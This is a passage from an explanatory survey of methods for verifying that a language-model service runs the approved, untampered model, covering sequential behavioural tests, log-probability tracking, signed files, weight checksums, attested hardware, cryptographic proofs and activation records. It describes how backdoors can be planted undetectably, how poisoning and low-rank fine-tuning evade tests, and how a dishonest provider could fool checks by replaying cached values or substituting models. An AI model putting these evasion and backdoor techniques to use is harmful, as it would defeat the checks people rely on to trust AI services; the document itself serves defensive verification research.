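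One standard way to turn a p-value into a bet is to multiply the fortune by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of its previous size. With α = 0.01, the alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 100. Starting from a fortune of 1, it would take three consecutive checks with p-values of 0.01 to set off the alarm, which would raise the fortune to 125.

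The drawback is that the fortune shrinks while the model stays unchanged, typically by about 18% per check with this bet. After 100 such checks, it would take about 15 p-values of 0.01 to trigger the alarm instead of three. The customer can restart with a new unit from time to time, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use sequential testing in a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests to a service and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. It compares these lists with a baseline from the start of monitoring, using the energy distance

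2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are lists from the baseline, Y and Y′ are new ones, and the bars mean the distance between two lists. This is closely related to MMD. If the lists for A and B were one unit apart, the energy distance in the earlier example would also be 0.5. A permutation test gives a p-value, which the system adds to the accumulated evidence. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

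Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model's family, version, software, precision and temperature, one at a time. It detected the first four changes at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change produced a single alarm. These trials are too few to establish a long-run false-positive rate. An unrepresentative baseline could be a particular problem because it would affect every later comparison in the same way.

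On live services, they compared several providers' versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model. In November 2025, the version from its developer, Moonshot, triggered no alarms, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version did. A service that alternates between different machines or settings might trigger alarms this often even if nobody is updating the model. In December, another provider, Parasail, triggered an alarm because it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed, as the company confirmed.

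Checks with 800 requests cost far more than checks with the near-tie prompts described earlier, which need only 15 answers at a time. However, Stability Monitor can use the same prompts for every service and keep using them after the model changes, whereas near-tie prompts may then stop working.

### When the service returns log probabilities

Sampled text is an inefficient way to measure small changes in probability. If the probability of a token rises from 0.70 to 0.72, a customer who sees only text would need about 8,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level. If the service returns log probabilities, the customer can see the token's log probability rise from −0.357 to −0.329. If rounding makes individual readings vary by about 0.01, ten readings from each version are enough to make the difference clear.

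Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here, n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

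They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The probability that it scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the Hamming test. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Taking one reading an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for collecting one reply an hour to each of the Hamming test's prompts.

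Chauvin and colleagues then took hourly readings from 189 services for more than four months. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above each service's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, but no provider confirmed any. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly.

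Log probabilities are most useful for detecting small, lasting changes to a service that reports them honestly. Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned them. A check of the first token will also miss a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A dishonest provider could store the old values for a known test prompt and return those. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* suggests a partial safeguard. A model's log probabilities satisfy a geometric constraint that depends on its weights, and producing such values without the weights is practically infeasible. But a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for an open one can easily get the open model's weights.

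### What an alarm means

A positive result from any of these tests means that the replies, or their log probabilities, probably follow a different distribution from the reference. Several causes can produce the same result:

| Cause | Evidence that it can trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| Lower precision | Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues detected 4-bit models, but 8-bit ones were often much harder to detect |
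| New system prompt | Zhu and colleagues detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and Miao and colleagues' test often reacted to harmless instructions |
| Different hardware | Parasail's move to other machines set off Stability Monitor |
| Fine-tuning | Zhu and colleagues detected both harmless and harmful training within one pass through the data |

Miao and colleagues measured how often their test flagged a genuine model after they had changed only its instructions or settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lowercase letters or reply in a particular data format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. Minor changes affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 less, and the test flagged it in at most 31% of audits. Their method for identifying a substituted model doesn't solve this problem, because it picks whichever model on a list of candidates has the best-fitting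 stored answers. It could therefore name a substitute when only the genuine model's instructions or settings had changed.

A change can matter to customers even if its cause is innocent. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. The faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. In the same year, the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees. A test of the replies could have detected such a change, but a customer would need the provider's records or attested hardware to find out what had happened.

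A negative result is weak evidence against a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor responds only to a phrase that appears in one of every 100,000 prompts. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including the phrase, and a single strange reply would hardly affect the result. Questions about random numbers and colours would probably never include the phrase.

The test may still detect side effects of the training that planted the backdoor. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for only 42 steps and could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. But an attacker can make smaller changes. In one of Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, 256 steps of low-rank fine-tuning changed a small model's weights about 1/250 as much as the same number of ordinary steps. Low-rank changes were difficult to detect with any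 of the methods they compared, including the one based on log probabilities.

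## Exact checks with hashes, attested hardware and proofs

Exact checks can confirm that a service is running exactly the approved model, because they treat any difference as a mismatch. Tests of sampled text can only show that the service has probably changed. The table lists the main kinds of exact check, along with activation records, which allow a small tolerance.

| Check | What the verifier learns | Who has to cooperate | Attacks it covers |
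|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Whether the file is the one the publisher signed | The publisher and whoever loads the file | Changes in storage or during download |
| Checksums on memory | Whether the weights in use still match the ones that were loaded | The operator of the computer | Flipped bits |
| Attested hardware | Which program and model a protected processor loaded | The provider and the chip's manufacturer | Substitution, compression and altered files |
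| Proof of computation | Whether a model or an answer came from the agreed calculation | The provider | Any departure from that calculation |
| Activation records | Whether the agreed model nearly reproduces the provider's activations | The provider | Substitution, heavy compression and hidden instructions |

### Signed model files

An attacker who can replace a model file on a website can usually replace the hash listed next to it too. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the file matches the signed hash.

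*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced signing tools from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), so the publisher lists the hash of each file and signs the whole list.

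Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for the model-sharing site Kaggle that automatically signs each model under the uploader's account. Users could then distinguish a model that Meta uploaded from one uploaded by an impostor.

Fewer people check signatures when they load a model. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators of model servers still have to set up this check by hand. The check need not take much computing time. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, in 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

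An attacker who controls the storage could replace a model with an older one that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known fault. The older model's signature would still be valid, so Kliukovkin proposes checking the signed name and version too. In this design the check happens only once, before the model starts, so another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards.

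Many people who download language models run a quantised file made by someone other than the developer, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The file's maker can sign it, but a dishonest maker can also sign a backdoored file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and compare the results exactly. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories that use GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to do this.

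The missing details were often small. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published descriptions. Once they supplied the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit, including three of the four 4-bit ones.

Liu and Tsai recommend requiring an exact match rather than accepting small differences. If small differences are accepted, random changes to about 0.2% of the weights (3 million in a model with 1.5 billion) could pass as harmless variation between computers. The looser test also completely missed a targeted edit to the weights that represent individual tokens.

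### Checksums on weights in memory

Checking a signature can't reveal a bit that an attacker flips after the model has loaded. To catch this, the operator can divide the weights in memory into groups, store a checksum for each group, and recalculate the checksums while the model runs.

The simplest checksum is the sum of a group's weights, but two bit flips can cancel out. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and 12, and an attacker flips the bit worth 8 in both. They become 13 and 4, and the sum is still 17. *RADAR* (2021) uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding them. If the key negates only the second weight, the checksum changes from −7 to 9. The check would still miss this pair if the key negated both weights or neither, but an attacker without the key can't know whether it does. *HASHTAG* (2021) uses hashes instead of sums, so several flips are less likely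 to go unnoticed.

*DeepNcode* (2024) estimates that checking the weights on every run would add about 37% to the running time. Checking once every 1,000 runs would add about 0.04%, and *DeepNcode* argues that this is frequent enough because an attacker needs much longer to flip several weights. The argument is weaker for a backdoor that needs only one flip.

For a language model on a server, scanning the weights every few minutes should add little overhead, because the processor already has to read most of them from memory for each new token. *SilentStriker* (2025) calls the overhead of scanning billions of weights prohibitive, which may be too pessimistic in this case.

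*SANAI* (2026) repairs flipped bits by embedding error-correcting information in the weights themselves. It protects the weights in groups, each of which can recover from only a few errors. In a small image classifier with groups made of neighbouring weights, an attack that flipped 500 bits left 22 groups with more than the four errors the code could correct. SANAI therefore uses a secret key to scatter each group's weights. With this arrangement, it restored language models to their exact original performance after every targeted attack in one set of tests.

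Software protection matters more now that attacks like the one by Lin and colleagues can bypass the error correction built into graphics memory. But only the operator can run these checks, so a cloud customer would have to trust the operator's results.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware lets a customer check what a remote computer is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other programs can't read or alter. The processor can sign a statement containing hashes of the program that ran there and the data it ran on. The customer compares these hashes with the approved ones.

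*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to use such hardware for neural networks. The protected area of an Intel processor then held 128 megabytes, while the weights of one common image classifier took up 189. DeepAttest therefore kept the model outside this area and hid a pattern of bits in some of its weights. The protected area extracted the pattern and stopped the model if even one bit was wrong. This could expose a substituted model, but a change to weights that didn't carry the pattern might go unnoticed. The main aim was the commercial one of letting a device's manufacturer control which models customers ran on it.

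Size is less of a barrier now that data-centre graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected modes. The provider still has to buy suitable hardware, and encrypting data on its way in and out adds some delay. Kliukovkin reports that KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers, can now decrypt models inside a trusted execution environment. This keeps the weights secret but doesn't show that they are the approved ones. The corresponding integrity check was still a proposal in July 2026.

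Customers also need evidence that the attested model produced the answers they receive. Otherwise, a provider could keep the approved model on a protected machine and answer some requests with a different model. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version.

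### Proofs of training and of answers

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the provider's hardware. The provider returns the result of a calculation along with data that would be practically impossible to produce if the result were wrong.

In *VeriDL*, Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021) designed such a proof for training. A customer sends data to a cloud company, which returns a model and a small proof that it trained the model correctly. The extended version of *VeriDL* (2021) works even if the customer no longer has the data. Dong and colleagues found that the method added little overhead in experiments on four data sets.

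Proofs are still extremely slow for large language models. *DiFR* cites a system that needs 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For the 13-billion version, the system zkLLM took 986 seconds for one step and 803 seconds for a second. *DiFR* describes the second step as making the proof, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes it as checking the proof.

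Ong and colleagues calculate that the two steps would take about 23 and 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. These estimates are probably too high because they assume a separate proof for each token, when a computer can process a finished text in one pass. But even half an hour for one pass is far too slow for a chat service. Many proof systems also require the provider to rewrite the model using a limited set of operations, which can make its answers worse.

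### Activation records with a tolerance

Ong and colleagues propose a check that takes much less computation. While the model generates a reply, the provider saves a compact record of its internal activations. A verifier with a copy of the same model later runs the prompt and the reply through it and compares the activations with the record. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

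An ordinary hash of the activations wouldn't work, because different processors round the numbers differently. Rounding affects small activations most, so TOPLOC records only the 128 largest in the last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for all the layer's activations over the same 32 tokens.

The computer stores each activation as a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two. For example, it stores 5 as 1.25 × 4 and 6 as 1.5 × 4, which have the same power of two, and 3 as 1.5 × 2, which has a different one. The verifier recalculates 128 activations and raises an alarm if the power of two differs in more than 38 of them. The table shows why Ong and colleagues chose this limit.

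| What differs between provider and verifier | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| A short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

When the powers match, the verifier also compares the remaining digits. This exposed 16-bit calculation when the verifier expected 32-bit.

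Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they set the detection thresholds after examining the same measurements, so this isn't an independent test. Smaller changes also produce results closer to those of the original model. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was small enough that reliable detection might require matching hardware, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a change of model.

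*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method while training a language model with the help of computers that the project didn't control. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. The verifier can therefore check a random sample and penalise any provider that fails. If a provider falsifies 500 batches and the verifier checks 1% of all batches, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

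Activation records don't show how the provider chose the text. A provider could write a reply with another model, or by hand, and then run it through the approved model to produce a perfect record. This would save less money, because the provider would still have to run the approved model once, but an attacker who wants to plant a false answer may not care about the cost.

*DiFR* closes this gap by making the random choice of tokens repeatable. Many services choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same seed, a value that determines the whole series of random numbers, they should nearly always choose the same token. When they don't, the verifier calculates

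score = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (zₜ + T·gₜ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number, T is the temperature and t is the token that the provider chose. Suppose the verifier's three highest totals are 2.40, 2.39 and 0.40. If the provider chose the second token, the score is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it chose the third, the score is 2.00, which is much harder to explain that way.

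In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the average score over 300 tokens detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Compact activation records needed only two tokens, but they can't verify the choice of text. For an open model, a customer who sets the temperature to zero doesn't need a shared seed, because this removes the random numbers from the formula.

The verifier sets the alarm threshold by measuring scores on every kind of hardware and software it accepts, so each addition can widen the tolerance. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the verifier could detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the hardware matched, but struggled when it had to accept two types of processor. One software package produced differences about as large as those from storing some intermediate results with 8 bits, so *DiFR* excluded it from the accepted set in the main analysis.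 A customer who allowed that package would have to tolerate a similar loss of precision from other providers.

### Backdoors that no querying can find

Cryptography provides the strongest argument for exact checks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any loan application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

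They proved that a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers. The proof relies on the same kind of standard cryptographic assumptions as digital signatures. It applies to every efficient way of choosing test inputs, including sensitive samples, near-ties and methods that nobody has invented yet.

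A verifier who holds the original file and can read the suspect one can detect the tampering by comparing hashes, because adding a backdoor changes the file. But if the verifier can only query the suspect model, having the original doesn't help them find an input that reveals the backdoor.

The original classifier can still help after an attack. If the bank keeps every loan application, it can run them all through the original and find any that the suspect model answered differently. These would include any application the attacker used to trigger the backdoor, which the bank couldn't find before the attack. If the bank rechecks only 1% of applications, it has a 1% chance of catching a backdoor that the attacker used once.

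When a company trains a model to order, there may be no original to compare it with. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A proof of correct training would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the trainer obtained those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this is possible with other common training methods.

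These theorems don't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned training data, and many had side effects that tests could find. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on what poisoning can hide. If the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the attacker's training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then learn it by running the same procedure.

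However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a customer who has never seen an attack has none. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Unchanged does not mean clean

Exact checks don't help if the model already contained a backdoor when it was approved. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data, the resulting model can have a valid signature, run on attested hardware and produce correct proofs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that checking only the model may miss poisoned data. It adds that developers lack an efficient way to link a model cryptographically to verified records of its training data.

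Repeating a calculation has the same weakness. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker can design full-precision weights so that quantising them correctly produces a harmful model. An outsider who repeats the quantisation will reproduce the published file exactly and find nothing wrong.

Most exact checks also depend on the provider's cooperation, and a customer can't force a cloud provider to buy attested hardware, generate proofs or save activations. Tests that use only a service's answers don't need this cooperation. They can't find a cryptographically hidden backdoor, but a provider that switches to a cheaper model can't easily use cryptography to hide the switch, because the cheaper model gives different answers to ordinary prompts.
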